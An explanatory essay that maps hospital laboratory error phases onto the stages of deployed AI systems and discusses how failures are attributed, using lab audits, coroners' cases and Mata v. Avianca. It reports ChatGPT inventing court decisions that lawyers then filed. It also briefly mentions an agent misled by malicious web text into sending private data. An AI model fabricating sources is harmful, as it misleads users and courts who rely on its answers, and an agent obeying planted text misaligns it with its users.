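# Where failures in deployed AI systems occur outside the model itself

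## The stages of a laboratory test and of an AI system in use

An AI system in use consists of a trained model and the steps around it. People or other software choose the model's input. Someone reads the output, passes it on and acts on it, and if something goes wrong, someone has to notice and tell whoever can fix it. When the system does harm, the fault may lie in the model or in one of these other steps. A better model does not correct a fault in the other steps, such as a hospital entering the wrong patient's scan.

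Hospital laboratories have studied where errors occur in their own tests for decades. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* (Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues, 2020) concludes that most of the errors they find occur before or after the measurement itself. The stages into which laboratories divide a test also apply fairly well to AI, though they fit badly in a few places.

### One blood test, from order to treatment

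Laboratory professionals use the term "total testing process" for every step from the decision to order a test to what the doctor does about the result. *The Clinical Laboratory Is an Integral Component to Health Care Delivery* (Lubin, Astles and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into eleven steps. An older name for it is the "brain-to-brain loop", because it starts with a question in a doctor's mind and ends there with a decision.

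Suppose a doctor suspects diabetes and orders an HbA1c test, which measures how much sugar has attached to the haemoglobin in the blood. The doctor enters the request. A nurse checks who the patient is, draws blood into a tube and labels the tube at the bedside. A porter carries it to the laboratory, where staff register it and load it into an analyser. The analyser produces a number. A program or a member of staff checks that the number is plausible, then releases it to the doctor with the normal range. The doctor reads it, decides whether the patient has diabetes, tells the patient and perhaps prescribes a drug.

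The pre-analytical phase is everything before the measurement, the analytical phase is the measurement itself, and the post-analytical phase is everything after it. Some authors call the choice of test "pre-pre-analytical" and the action on the result "post-post-analytical". Mrazek and colleagues include these steps in the pre-analytical and post-analytical phases, which is simpler. They also point out that error counts have traditionally covered only the steps from drawing blood to releasing the result, so they may miss a badly chosen test or an ignored result.

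A typical pre-analytical error is putting one patient's blood in a tube labelled for another. HSIB, the body that investigated safety problems in England's health service, examined a case in a maternity unit where the only midwife on duty took blood from two women during a shift of more than twelve hours. Both sets of tubes reached the laboratory labelled with the first woman's details, but one set came with the second woman's request form. Laboratory staff spotted the mismatch. If they had missed it, the analyser could have worked perfectly and still produced a result for the wrong person.

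Analytical errors happen inside the machine, so a result can be wrong even when there was no mistake with the patient, the tube or the doctor. The MHRA, the UK regulator of medical devices, described one such error in *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025). Some of these analysers gave HbA1c readings that were too high, and doctors told people that they had diabetes or pre-diabetes when they did not. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reported that 55,000 people would need further tests, and that some had taken medication they did not need.

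A correct result can go unread after the measurement. *Stephen Rhodes* (Siddique, 2026), a coroner's report, describes a 66-year-old delivery driver who saw a doctor about shortness of breath. His level of a blood marker for heart failure was 3,473, when the normal level for his age is below 400, and the laboratory advised a specialist referral within two weeks. The practice filed the result as normal. Mr Rhodes collapsed at work six months later and died. The practice could receive several hundred reports a day, and one suggestion at the inquest was that the abnormal value had not appeared on the front page or in red. The laboratory now shows abnormal values on the first page of its reports.

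### One scan, read with an AI tool

Software that marks suspected tumours on CT scans has a place in a similar sequence to the analyser's. A doctor requests a scan. A radiographer checks the patient's name and captures the images, and the hospital's computers send them to the tool. The tool returns an output, such as an outline around each suspicious spot with a score beside it. A radiologist looks at the outlines and the images together, decides what they mean and writes a report. The doctor who requested the scan receives the report and refers, treats or reassures the patient. Anyone who later discovers that the tool missed a tumour, or that the scan belonged to somebody else, has to tell the people who can put it right.

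The tool performs one step in that chain. Failures at the other steps are much older than AI, and English coroners have documented several.

The *input stage* covers the capture, entry, retrieval and wording of what the model receives. For the scan tool, the input is the images and the name attached to them; for a chatbot, it is the user's question and any documents the software looks up. *Pamela Honeybone* (Cundy, 2025) describes how staff at a hospital in Scarborough attributed findings to Mrs Honeybone, who was 90, after scanning another patient with the same first name. Neither the doctor who brought the other patient down nor the radiographer had checked who she was, and no improvement in a scan-reading tool would have helped.

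*Interpretation* is what a person or program takes an output to mean. In *Sybil Morgan-Gray*, for example, Brittain (2025) wrote to the UK regulator about blood gas analysers that display a glucose level too low to record as a row of dashes and a downward arrow. Most medical staff know the symbol, but a reader can also take it to mean that the machine could not analyse the sample. For one patient, two such results, both correct, appeared within minutes of each other, and nobody acted on them. By the time staff recognised the low blood sugar, hours later, the patient had a brain injury.

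A *handoff* passes an output, a task or a warning to the next person or system that must act. *Richard Roe* (Milburn, 2024) examines a case in which the image and its reading were both sound. A CT scan in October 2021 showed evidence of pancreatic cancer, and the radiologist asked for a review, but nobody reviewed the scan or acted on it as requested. A second scan fourteen months later showed that the cancer had spread.

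*Reporting* means telling the people who can correct a failure what happened. (Laboratories also use the word for sending a result to the doctor, which here counts as a handoff.) In Mrs Honeybone's case, a radiologist recognised the mix-up on 15 October 2024, but the doctors treating her did not learn of it until late October, after her death on the 19th. The hospital trust opened its investigation in late November. By then, Cundy found, the trust could not identify some of the staff involved, and others remembered nothing. Late reporting delays the correction and also destroys evidence of where the failure began.

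Set side by side, the two sequences look like this.

| Laboratory phase | Blood test | Scan-reading tool | Stage of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-analytical | Identify the patient; draw, label and carry the sample | Identify the patient; capture the images and send them to the tool | Input stage |
| Analytical | The analyser measures the sample | The tool produces outlines and scores | Served model (weights plus the software that runs them) |
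| Post-analytical | The doctor reads the number | The radiologist reads the outlines and scores | Interpretation |
| Post-analytical | The laboratory sends the result to the doctor | The radiologist's report goes to the doctor in charge | Handoff |
| Post-analytical | The doctor treats the patient | The doctor treats the patient | Action |
| No phase of its own | Staff tell the laboratory, maker or regulator about an error | Staff tell the hospital, maker or regulator about an error | Reporting |

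The order of the rows is a simplification. A laboratory sends its result before the doctor interprets it, whereas the radiologist interprets the tool's output before sending anything on. Long chains contain several handoffs and interpretations.

### What counts as the model

Strictly, the model is the trained weights, a very large set of numbers that turn an input into an output. People use the *served model*, which is the weights together with everything that runs them. In a chatbot, this includes the system prompt (standing instructions the operator places before the user's text), the sampling code that picks each next word from the probabilities the weights produce, and filters that block certain inputs or outputs. It also includes the routing that decides which version of the model or which server handles a request, and the hardware that runs the system.

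A laboratory analyser corresponds to the served model. The analyser combines a method of measurement with pumps, sensors, calibration and software, and a fault in any of these is an analytical fault. Similarly, a badly written system prompt, or a routing bug that sends requests to the wrong version of the model, is an analytical fault even though it occurs outside the model itself. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals review AI failures case by case, much as surgeons review deaths and complications, and lists prompts, hidden system instructions and model settings among the factors a failure may depend on. A doctor who sees a bad output can rarely tell which of these produced it.

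The share of failures counted as outside the model can change with where the boundary is drawn. Suppose a hospital traces six of its scan tool's twenty failures to the weights, four to the software that serves them, and ten to input, interpretation and handoff. Then 70% of the failures are outside the model if "the model" means only the weights, and 50% if it also includes the serving software. Later sections therefore give the boundary used for each figure.

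The comparison is also loose when the input is bad. An analyser cannot detect that the blood in the tube came from the wrong arm, and nobody expects it to, but people do sometimes expect an AI system to notice a bad input. One of the illustrative cases in Mui and colleagues concerns methotrexate, a drug for which confusing a weekly dose with a daily one is a known hazard. The medication history was incomplete, and an outside pill bottle gave daily dosing. The reviewers classed this as the trigger, but they located the mechanism of failure in the AI system's deference to the bottle. On a strict laboratory analogy, it would be only an input error. How to classify such a case is disputed.

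Reading an image can also belong to different phases, depending on who or what reads it first. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, places some errors of interpretation in the analytical phase, such as a pathologist's diagnosis that a second reader disputes. That makes sense when the expert's reading is the test. When software produces the first reading and the expert reviews it, the expert's work belongs to the post-analytical phase, even though it is much the same work.

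The choice of test has no neat counterpart in AI systems either. Laboratories count an unsuitable test as a pre-analytical error. Using a scan-reading tool on a kind of patient it was never meant for is a similar mistake, and it also occurs outside the model. But it is odd to call this a failure of input, because the mistake is made before there is any input, and every image may arrive in perfect condition.

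*Who's Running QC on Artificial Intelligence?* (Raymond, 2026), an opinion piece by a pathologist, argues that hospitals should govern clinical AI as they govern analysers, but concedes one difference in the form of the output. It says an analyser's wrong answer is a number, which a doctor can question and retest, while an AI system can return a fluent, confident wrong answer that persuades because it is coherent. This seems right, though incomplete, and suggests that interpretation deserves more attention with AI than with blood tests. Terse outputs also mislead people, as the dashes and arrow in Ms Morgan-Gray's case show.

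Raymond also compares model drift, the gradual decline of an AI tool's accuracy, to an analyser slipping out of calibration. The causes can differ, because an analyser out of calibration has itself changed, while an AI tool can lose accuracy even if its weights stay the same. *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026), a policy brief from the laboratory association ADLM, explains that this happens when patient populations, clinical practices and diagnostic methods change. Such a loss of accuracy can be classed as a fault in the model or in the decision to keep using it, depending on where one draws the line.

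### Errors and harm, shares and rates

An *error* is a step that goes wrong, whether or not anyone is harmed. *Harm* is injury or loss that somebody suffers. An AI *incident* is an event that a database or authority has recorded as linking an AI system to harm or near-harm. Many errors never become incidents, because somebody catches them or nobody notices them. SHOT's *Near Miss* (2025), part of the annual report of the UK scheme that monitors transfusion safety, lists cases of wrong blood in the tube under the heading "Error reports with no harm".

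Counting errors is a poor way to measure harm, because a grave error can also do little damage. *Mismatched transfusion of 8 AB0-incompatible units of packed red blood cells* (Rudlof, Just and colleagues, 2011) describes a woman with blood group O who received eight units of group A because a tube labelled with her name held another patient's blood. That mistake can kill, but she never showed signs of the severe destruction of red cells that the doctors feared. She died four weeks later, and they attributed her death mainly to the initial treatment of a different disease. In Mrs Honeybone's case, too, the coroner could not establish that the scan of the wrong patient contributed to her death.

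Engineers have a rough method for keeping these things apart. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies it to scan reading with AI support. Experts go through the process step by step, list the ways each step could fail, and score every failure for occurrence (O), severity (S) and lack of detectability (D). In the usual form of the method they multiply the scores into a risk priority number:

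RPN = O × S × D

In one failure from the paper's example, the AI tool misses tumours and the treatment decision goes ahead without an experienced specialist reviewing the images. If a specialist reviewed them carefully, the same miss would score far lower on D. The danger of a model error therefore depends partly on a stage after the model. Experts assign the scores in advance by judgement, not measurement.

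A *share* is the fraction of all failures that occur at one stage, and a *rate* is the number of failures at that stage per use. HSIB reports both for wrong blood in the tube. The rate is between one in 1,986 and one in 3,448 transfusion samples. The share, taken from England's antenatal blood screening programmes, was 3% of the incidents reported in 2018/19, which on its own does not show how often the mistake happens. Calculating a rate requires a count of all uses, and this is often missing. HSIB, for example, could find no national figure for how many blood samples the health service takes.

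The share of errors that occur in one phase and the rate of those errors can also change independently. Suppose a laboratory runs 100,000 tests and makes 60 pre-analytical errors, 15 analytical and 25 post-analytical. It then buys a better analyser, and the analytical errors fall to 5. The pre-analytical share rises from 60% to 67%, although the rate stays at 60 per 100,000 tests. Similarly, if AI models improve and nothing else changes, a growing share of the remaining failures will lie outside the models.

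## What audits of hospital laboratories found

The best-known figures on where laboratory errors occur come from two audits of a single laboratory in Padua, Italy, which Mario Plebani and Paolo Carraro carried out in 1996 and 2006. They found that fewer than one error in six happened during measurement. Most later audits elsewhere also found that a small share of errors occurred during measurement, but the size of that share varied, largely because the auditors looked for errors in different ways. The most common errors are not the ones most likely to hurt a patient.

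### The two Padua audits

Both audits covered the hospital's "stat" laboratory, which handles urgent tests, and four departments that used it: internal medicine, nephrology, surgery and intensive care. For three months, doctors and nurses in those departments looked closely at every result and recorded any they doubted. They used special notebooks, according to *A study of error rates in laboratory medicine* (2007), a summary on a website run by the analyser maker Radiometer. A laboratory physician visited the departments every day to investigate, and the audits counted only confirmed errors.

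*Mistakes in a stat laboratory* (Plebani and Carraro, 1997) reported 189 mistakes among 40,490 analyses, or 0.47%. Of these mistakes, 68.2% were pre-analytical, 13.3% analytical and 18.5% post-analytical. In the second audit, *Errors in a Stat Laboratory* (Carraro and Plebani, 2007), clinicians queried 393 findings among 51,746 analyses, and the laboratory confirmed 160 of those findings as errors. Of the confirmed errors, 61.9% were pre-analytical, 15% analytical and 23.1% post-analytical.

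Badly filled tubes were the most common problem before measurement. Misidentification affected only three patients in 2006 but accounted for 14 errors, because the auditors counted each affected test separately. The main problem after measurement in 2006 was late results.

The rates tell more about the decade between the audits than the shares do. Plebani (2010), in *The detection and prevention of errors in laboratory medicine*, sets them out per million analyses:

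| Phase | 1996 | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-analytical | 3,186 | 1,913 | −40% |
| Analytical | 617 | 464 | −25% |
| Post-analytical | 864 | 715 | −17% |
| All errors | 4,667 | 3,092 | −34% |

Analytical errors became rarer, but their share of all errors rose from 13.3% to 15% because pre-analytical errors fell faster. The paper gives the second analytical error rate as 646, apparently a mistake, since 15% of 3,092 is 464.

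Both audits found few analytical errors, 25 in the first and 24 in the second. Chance alone could easily produce 25 out of 189 if the true share were anywhere between about 9% and 19%. A single local fault can also change the proportions. James Westgard's *Errors before the Laboratory* (2007), a commentary by a specialist in laboratory quality control, attributes all the post-analytical errors of 2006 to one problem with the laboratory's computer system.

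### Other ways of finding errors

Plebani's review *Errors in clinical laboratories or errors in laboratory medicine?* (2006) reports that, across earlier surveys, 46% to 68.2% of errors occurred before the measurement (pre-analytical) and 18.5% to 47% after it (post-analytical). James Westgard quotes an older review in which the share of errors in the measurement itself (analytical) reached 32%. In all of these surveys most errors occurred outside the measurement, but the split between the steps before and after it varied considerably.

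*The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory* (Van Moll, Egberts and colleagues, 2023) examines incidents that staff chose to report at the University Medical Center Utrecht. Of 600 reports about diagnostic tests from 2017 and 2018, 327 concerned laboratory testing. The researchers classed 77.1% of the errors as pre-analytical, 13.5% as analytical and 8.0% as post-analytical. The analytical share is close to Padua's, but the post-analytical share is about a third of what Carraro and Plebani found there in 2006.

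This is probably partly because of who files the reports. Laboratory workers, who are trained to report every incident, filed about a third of the Utrecht reports. They notice a missing or unlabelled tube but seldom see what a doctor does with a result, and a doctor who misreads a result usually does not know there is anything to report. Only one of the 327 reports concerned a doctor who misinterpreted a result, and two concerned a doctor who did not read one. Yet van Moll and colleagues cite a study of malpractice claims over outpatient diagnoses in which misinterpreted test results contributed to 37% of the errors.

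In the largest recent audit, *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors in clinical laboratory testing*, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 37.7 million results from a laboratory in St Louis, in the United States, between January 2022 and May 2023. They combined incident reports with records of technologists' interventions and automated searches of the laboratory's computer system. Of the 87,317 errors they found, 98.4% were pre-analytical and 0.5% analytical, the most uneven split among these audits. Seven in ten errors were haemolysis, in which red blood cells burst and leak their contents into the sample.

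Equipment can flag haemolysis automatically, so a search of computer records finds tens of thousands of cases, but subtler errors leave less evidence in those records. Analytical errors came to about 12 per million results in St Louis and 464 per million analyses in the second Padua audit. The two methods probably detected different kinds of errors, since the St Louis analysers are unlikely to have been nearly forty times more reliable.

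An audit's results can depend heavily on what it counts as an error. *Assessment of Clinical Hematology Laboratory Performance Using Sigma Metrics and Associated Factors* reports that 77.9% of errors at a hospital laboratory in Dessie, Ethiopia, were pre-analytical. The researchers checked 12,402 request forms and counted missing details as errors. Every form lacked the patient's clinical history, which added one error per form. The listed request-form errors total 36,109. If the pre-analytical total of 43,148 includes all of them, removing them would make post-analytical errors the majority, at 57%.

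| Audit | How errors came to light | Errors | Pre-analytical | Analytical | Post-analytical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padua, 1996 | Clinicians doubted a result | 189 | 68.2% | 13.3% | 18.5% |
| Padua, 2006 | Clinicians doubted a result | 160 | 61.9% | 15.0% | 23.1% |
| Utrecht, 2017–18 | Staff filed a report | 327 | 77.1% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| St Louis, 2022–23 | Computer records, interventions and reports | 87,317 | 98.4% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
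| St Louis, without haemolysis | As above | 26,569 | 94.6% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Dessie, 2023 | Review that included request forms | 55,407 | 77.9% | 2.4% | 19.8% |

Some lists of laboratory errors go beyond testing. *Analysis and actions after laboratory errors in a Chinese university hospital* describes 51 incidents over eight years, of which 51% were pre-analytical, 4% analytical and 18% post-analytical. The rest include faults in information systems, staff skin reactions to gloves, and a patient who fainted from heat while waiting to give blood.

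Most audits leave out the doctor's choice of test. Mrazek and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which doctors ordered tests inappropriately about 20.6% of the time, on average, while the Padua audits found errors in less than 0.5% of analyses. If audits counted every unnecessary test as an error, these would far outnumber all other errors.

*From errors to excellence* (John, Favaloro and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 83 publications on pre-analytical errors and found inadequate standards for both definitions and units of measurement. Even a simple-sounding figure, the percentage of samples a laboratory rejects, ranges from 0.065% to 12.1% in audits from Saudi Arabia alone, according to *Partitioning All-Cause Pre-Analytical Laboratory Rejections* (2026). I would not read much into the difference between, say, 62% and 77% in two audits with different rules.

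### Wrong results that look right

The Padua method could find an error only if the result made a doctor or nurse suspicious, such as a potassium level that no living patient could have. A glucose reading that is 5% too high probably wouldn't raise suspicion, even though a miscalibrated analyser may give every patient tested that day a reading like this. The faulty HbA1c analysers described earlier gave similarly believable results.

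James Westgard raised a version of this objection in a 2007 commentary. The Padua method does not count a problem that a laboratory discovers itself, such as an analyser drifting outside its limits, unless someone on a ward has also noticed it. The commentary also describes an audit at a university laboratory in Texas that relied on the laboratory's own quality records. It listed 196 errors in six months, none of them analytical. Westgard doubts that any laboratory could run for six months without one of its tests going out of control.

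Sten Westgard, who writes for the same quality-control website, later used the Padua laboratory's own monitoring data to challenge the usual conclusion. *Sigma-metrics of Lab Processes, 2012* (Sten Westgard, 2012) converted the laboratory's 2011 figures to the sigma scale, on which a higher score means fewer defects. Six sigma corresponds to 3.4 defects per million, and the second Padua audit's overall error rate corresponds to about 4.3 sigma. The pre-analytical processes averaged about 4.6 sigma and the analytical ones about 3.3. *A New Look at Italian Error Rates* (Sten Westgard, 2014) added up the laboratory's 2013 figures and got about 19,000 pre-analytical defects per million and about 32,000 analytical ones.

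That comparison is weaker than it looks. The analytical defects are failed quality checks, and a laboratory that fails a check can hold back patients' results until it finds the cause. The lowest score in the 2011 data, 2.1 sigma, is for tests that lacked the safeguard of an external quality survey, but their results may still have been good. The 2013 totals also add together percentages with different bases (requests, samples and quality checks). Sten Westgard acknowledges that the list of pre-analytical defects was incomplete and that overly strict limits cause false alarms.

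Clinicians may have missed some analytical errors. In 2006 the Padua laboratory confirmed 24 analytical errors and 136 others. For the true numbers to be equal, clinicians would have had to miss 112 analytical errors, more than four in every five, while catching every error of other kinds. This seems implausible for gross errors but quite likely for small shifts in calibration. The audits therefore support the claim that most errors large enough to notice occur outside the analysis, but they don't show how many small analytical errors there were.

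Plebani accepts that analytical quality is still unsatisfactory, with common chemistry and clotting tests reaching three to four sigma at best, but he also thinks it has improved greatly since earlier decades. He is particularly concerned about immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect a substance, because other material in the blood can interfere with them and produce a grossly wrong result.

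Pre-analytical errors can also go undetected. Jayanetti, Roxby and Badrick (2026), in *Key incidents identified by the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia*, report on a monitoring programme that recorded about 1.5 million incidents in 55 million testing episodes in 2024. They warn that the programme may undercount cases where one patient's blood is put in another's tube, because laboratories often cannot detect the mistake. The true share of errors that are pre-analytical could therefore be higher or lower than the recorded share.

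Sten Westgard points out that a badly filled tube usually affects one patient, whereas a fault in an analyser can affect hundreds or thousands of samples before anyone corrects it. Similarly, a flaw in a widely used AI model exposes everyone who uses it. Counting that flaw as one error and each bad input as another will understate the model's part in the harm.

### Which errors harmed patients

In the first Padua audit, 74% of the mistakes did not affect the patient's outcome. However, 37 patients had unnecessary further investigations, and 12 received inappropriate care or changes of treatment. Plebani and Piva (2010), in *Medical Errors*, list some of the consequences in the two audits: needless admissions to critical care, inappropriate transfusions, and changes to treatment with heparin, which prevents clots, and digoxin, a heart drug. Across the literature, they estimate that 25–30%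 of laboratory errors have some effect on care and 6–10% lead to an adverse event or the risk of one.

Plebani and Piva argue that errors matter even if most are harmless, because a trivial error can reveal a weakness that would injure someone in slightly different circumstances. This is a good reason to investigate harmless errors, but errors and harm can be distributed quite differently, as they were in the Utrecht reports. The table counts harm as severe if van Moll and colleagues rated the consequences "major", such as wrong treatment, or "disastrous", such as death or permanent disability.

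| Phase | Errors | Errors with severe harm | Severe harm per error | Share of all severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-analytical | 252 | 10 | 4% | 40% |
| Analytical | 44 | 8 | 18% | 32% |
| Post-analytical | 26 | 7 | 27% | 28% |

The researchers' explanation is that a pre-analytical error often stops or delays the test. If a tube goes missing, the loss tends to be obvious, and someone has to draw the blood again, which is unpleasant. A wrong number can go unnoticed and affect treatment. In one Utrecht case, the laboratory reported a baby's level of lipase, an enzyme from the pancreas, as 858, and doctors began giving extra fluids for suspected pancreatitis. When the laboratory analysed the sample again, the level was 28.

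The percentages are rough because there were only 25 severe cases. A larger Canadian study, which van Moll and colleagues cite, had a similar result for the last phase. Among 12,278 safety reports from British Columbia, post-analytical events carried the highest risk of severe harm, though only 0.44% of all the reports involved severe harm. At Utrecht, the analytical phase accounted for 8 of the 25 severe cases, more than twice its share of all errors, but the other 17 began outside it.

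James Westgard makes the stronger claim that 24 of the 46 errors leading to inappropriate care in the second Padua audit were analytical. But the audit found only 24 analytical errors in total, so his claim is true only if every one of them led to inappropriate care. I suspect that somebody mixed up two figures.

### Why the analytical share is small

Laboratories used to make far more analytical errors. Plebani cites published rates of 162,116 errors per million tests in a 1947 paper by Belk and Sunderman and 447 per million in a 1997 paper by Witte and colleagues, which he calls a reduction of about 300-fold. The studies did not all measure the same thing, so the exact factor means little, but the rate clearly fell. If the first Padua audit had found analytical errors at the 1947 rate and everything else had stayed the same, analytical errors would have made up about 98% of the total.

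Plebani credits automation, better technology, standardised tests, better-trained staff and two kinds of quality control. Both kinds frequently test the analyser on samples with known values. In internal quality control, staff run such a sample themselves and, if the reading falls outside set limits, stop to look for the cause. In external quality assessment, an outside organisation sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results, which can expose a bias that a laboratory would not notice alone.

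This is much harder to do when a nurse identifies a patient or a doctor reads a result, and these steps also happen largely outside the laboratory's control. In Padua, doctors and nurses on the wards drew the blood. Mrazek and colleagues cite an observational study in which staff taking blood failed to follow patient identification guidelines in up to 16% of cases. When they labelled the tubes after drawing the blood, they did so away from the patient nearly a third of the time.

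The analytical phase's small share of errors is therefore partly a result of half a century of work on analysers. A new AI tool in the same hospital would not necessarily account for an equally small share. If nobody regularly checks the tool against cases with known answers, it could make more errors than the people around it, even if they make errors as often as the staff in Padua did.

### Reducing errors outside the measurement

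Errors outside the analyser can also fall steeply. In the first Padua audit, a common problem was that staff had drawn blood from an infusion line. Drip fluid contaminated these samples, and the analyser accurately measured the mixture. Mrazek and colleagues report that contaminated samples fell from 20.6% to 1.9% between the audits, and that Carraro and Plebani attributed the decline to corrective action.

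Those percentages appear to be shares of all errors, since 20.6% of 189 is 39 and 1.9% of 160 is 3. If so, these errors fell from about 960 to about 60 per million analyses, which would account for roughly 70% of the decline in pre-analytical errors between the audits. Other pre-analytical errors fell much less, and Plebani notes that new kinds of error appeared as staff adopted new computer procedures.

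A hospital laboratory at the University of Kansas had similar success in identifying, collecting and labelling samples, without changing its analysers. James Westgard describes how its staff used failure mode and effects analysis, the method introduced earlier for scoring possible failures, to cut the error rate from 0.19% to 0.024%.

Such gains take continuing effort. Mrazek and colleagues cite a survey in which most European laboratories said they recorded pre-analytical errors, but about a third of those never evaluated the data. Of those that did, roughly a quarter took no action when the results were unsatisfactory. Westgard, working on the same problem almost twenty years before the Kansas project, found it very difficult to keep nurses interested once the monitoring began. A plan for laboratory technologists to visit the wards regularly failed to win support, partly because of the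 cost and because nursing administrators did not think it important.

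## How one failure can be assigned to different stages

Most laboratory audits assign each error to a single phase. This is easy when a tube goes missing, but harder when an AI system makes a mistake that a person should have caught. Counting such failures requires an *attribution rule*, a rule for assigning each failure to a cause or stage. Different rules can produce very different percentages from the same failures.

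### The invented cases in Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had sued too late. His lawyers' reply, filed on 1 March 2023, cited court decisions that did not exist. Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) describes what happened in unusual detail, including the prompts given to ChatGPT.

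Steven Schwartz, who researched and wrote the reply, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Schwartz searched for the full text of one of them, *Varghese*, and could not find it. It is unclear from the opinion whether he searched before or after the filing.

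Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document because his colleague Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style and checked none of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of them. LoDuca forwarded this warning to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the filing. When the court ordered copies of the decisions, they submitted excerpts from ChatGPT. They did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May, and eventually acknowledged that six were invented.

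Above the Law, a legal news site, reports that the lawyers had to pay $5,000 and that the court dismissed Mata's claim. Mata might have lost even if his lawyers had replied honestly, so it is unclear whether the fake cases harmed him. They did waste the time of Avianca's lawyers and the court.

| Attribution rule | Useful for | What it picks out here | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First departure from correct working | Finding where an error began | ChatGPT invented cases | Served model |
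| Cause nearest the harm | Finding the last chance to prevent it | LoDuca filed the reply unchecked | Action |
| Cause without which no harm would have followed | Predicting what a change would prevent | The inventions, Schwartz's trust in them and the unchecked filing | Several |
| Cause cheapest to fix | Choosing a remedy | Nobody looked up every case and acted on the result | Interpretation |
| Party held responsible | Punishment and compensation | Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm | Interpretation and action |

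### Where each rule misleads

Laboratory audits mostly look for the first error, such as a mislabelled tube. Which error came first depends on what counts as one. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, so by his standard the first error was ChatGPT's invented cases. But Schwartz had also mistaken a text generator for a search engine, much as a doctor might order an unsuitable test. If that counts, the failure began before the model received any input. This method also leaves out every later chance to catch the mistake.

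The cause nearest the harm is often the easiest to identify from a short report, because it tends to be the last thing somebody did. Coders who classify incidents by this cause can easily blame that person and miss earlier causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, address this by treating an incident as a chain of causes. For example, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) might send private data to a stranger because it misunderstood its instructions. The misunderstanding is the nearest cause, but it may have resulted from malicious text on a web page and from software that failed to filter the text out.

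The nearest cause also depends on the harm in question. The March filing wasted the time of Avianca's lawyers. The punishment of the plaintiff's lawyers had more to do with what they did next, and Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's warning.

The legal term "proximate cause" is somewhat confusing because it need not mean the nearest cause. A jury instruction in CALI's textbook chapter *Negligence* gives it a meaning closer to the first departure, defining it as the cause that "naturally set the other causes in motion" and without which the injury would not have happened.

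Under the third rule, which lawyers call the "but for" test, something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This is the right test for predicting what a change would prevent, but too many causes pass it, including the serving cart. Parklane Plowden's *Beware the coincidence of location fallacy* discusses a driver who was too close to the car in front when someone made a U-turn that he could not reasonably have anticipated. If he had driven more slowly, he would have been further back and the crash would not have happened, but this did not make him liable.

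Percentages based on this test do not have to add up to 100. In a hundred cases like Mata's, a model that never invented decisions would have prevented every failure, and so would lawyers who looked up every citation and acted on what they found. Each change therefore gets 100%. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with causes of disease. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which two exposures account for 16.7% and 37.5% of cancers when calculated separately, or about 54% in total, but only about 44% when calculated together. Nobody in the example has both exposures. The figures differ because each separate calculation leaves the other exposure's extra cases out of the total number of cancers.

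It is therefore risky to assume that other causes can explain only the failures that one cause leaves unexplained. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* reports that people have used a figure of about 25% for the major risk factors for breast cancer to imply that the other 75% of cases have no known cause. Similarly, if better models would prevent 60% of an AI system's failures, better checking might still prevent far more than 40%.

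The test can also miss causes. Suppose a scan-reading tool receives the wrong patient's images, and would have missed the tumour on the right ones. Correcting either fault alone leaves the patient undiagnosed, so neither counts as a cause under the test. *Unraveling Causality* describes an alternative that epidemiologists use, the sufficient-cause model, which lists the combinations of conditions that together produce an outcome. In Mata's case, one combination is an invented court decision and a lawyer who files it without checking.

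To prevent the next failure, it makes sense to assign this one to the cause that is easiest to fix. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend putting borderline factors in whichever category best helps to identify a remedy. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision, so checking would have taken him little effort. But it adds up to a lot of work when millions of users have to repeat the check, and a developer could build it into the chatbot, which would make the remedy part of the served model.

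Responsibility depends on people's roles as well as on what went wrong. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 cases in a year in which New York State judges dealt with false citations or other false information. Six involved people representing themselves, whom judges were not fining heavily. Courts rule on the parties before them, so a count of sanctions will include many lawyers and few AI developers, regardless of what the developers did.

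Coders may also pick a cause without following any stated rule. Woodward argues in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that people single out one cause among many in regular ways, although the philosopher David Lewis dismissed the habit as "invidious discrimination". People tend to choose whatever is unusual or breaks a norm. In one example, a secretary cannot take down a message because a staff member and a faculty member have both taken pens. Only staff are allowed to take them, and people rate the faculty member's action as the stronger cause.

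In 2023 Schwartz told the court that he had never thought a chatbot could make up a case. Now that chatbots are well known to do this, filing without checking seems like the abnormal part. Over time, coders could start assigning the same kind of failure to the user instead of the model, even though it happens in exactly the same way.

### How one taxonomy codes the case

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts AI failures into six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. The title is Bajaj's term for a system failing while every measurement in use looks normal. Bajaj writes that in Mata's case "the model behaved as models do", and puts the case under safety and compliance because there was no step to verify ChatGPT's output before the filing.

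This coding follows partly from how the classes are defined. Each class is meant to identify a remedy and the team that can apply it, so choosing a class is close to choosing the easiest fix. The model class covers only shifts in a model's output, for example after an unannounced update, so a model that has always invented legal cases does not fit. A second coder noticed that the failure originated in the model in two incidents involving false legal advice or citations, but both coders classified these incidents by their consequences. Moving the two to the model class would increase it from 4 to 6 of the 36 public incidents.

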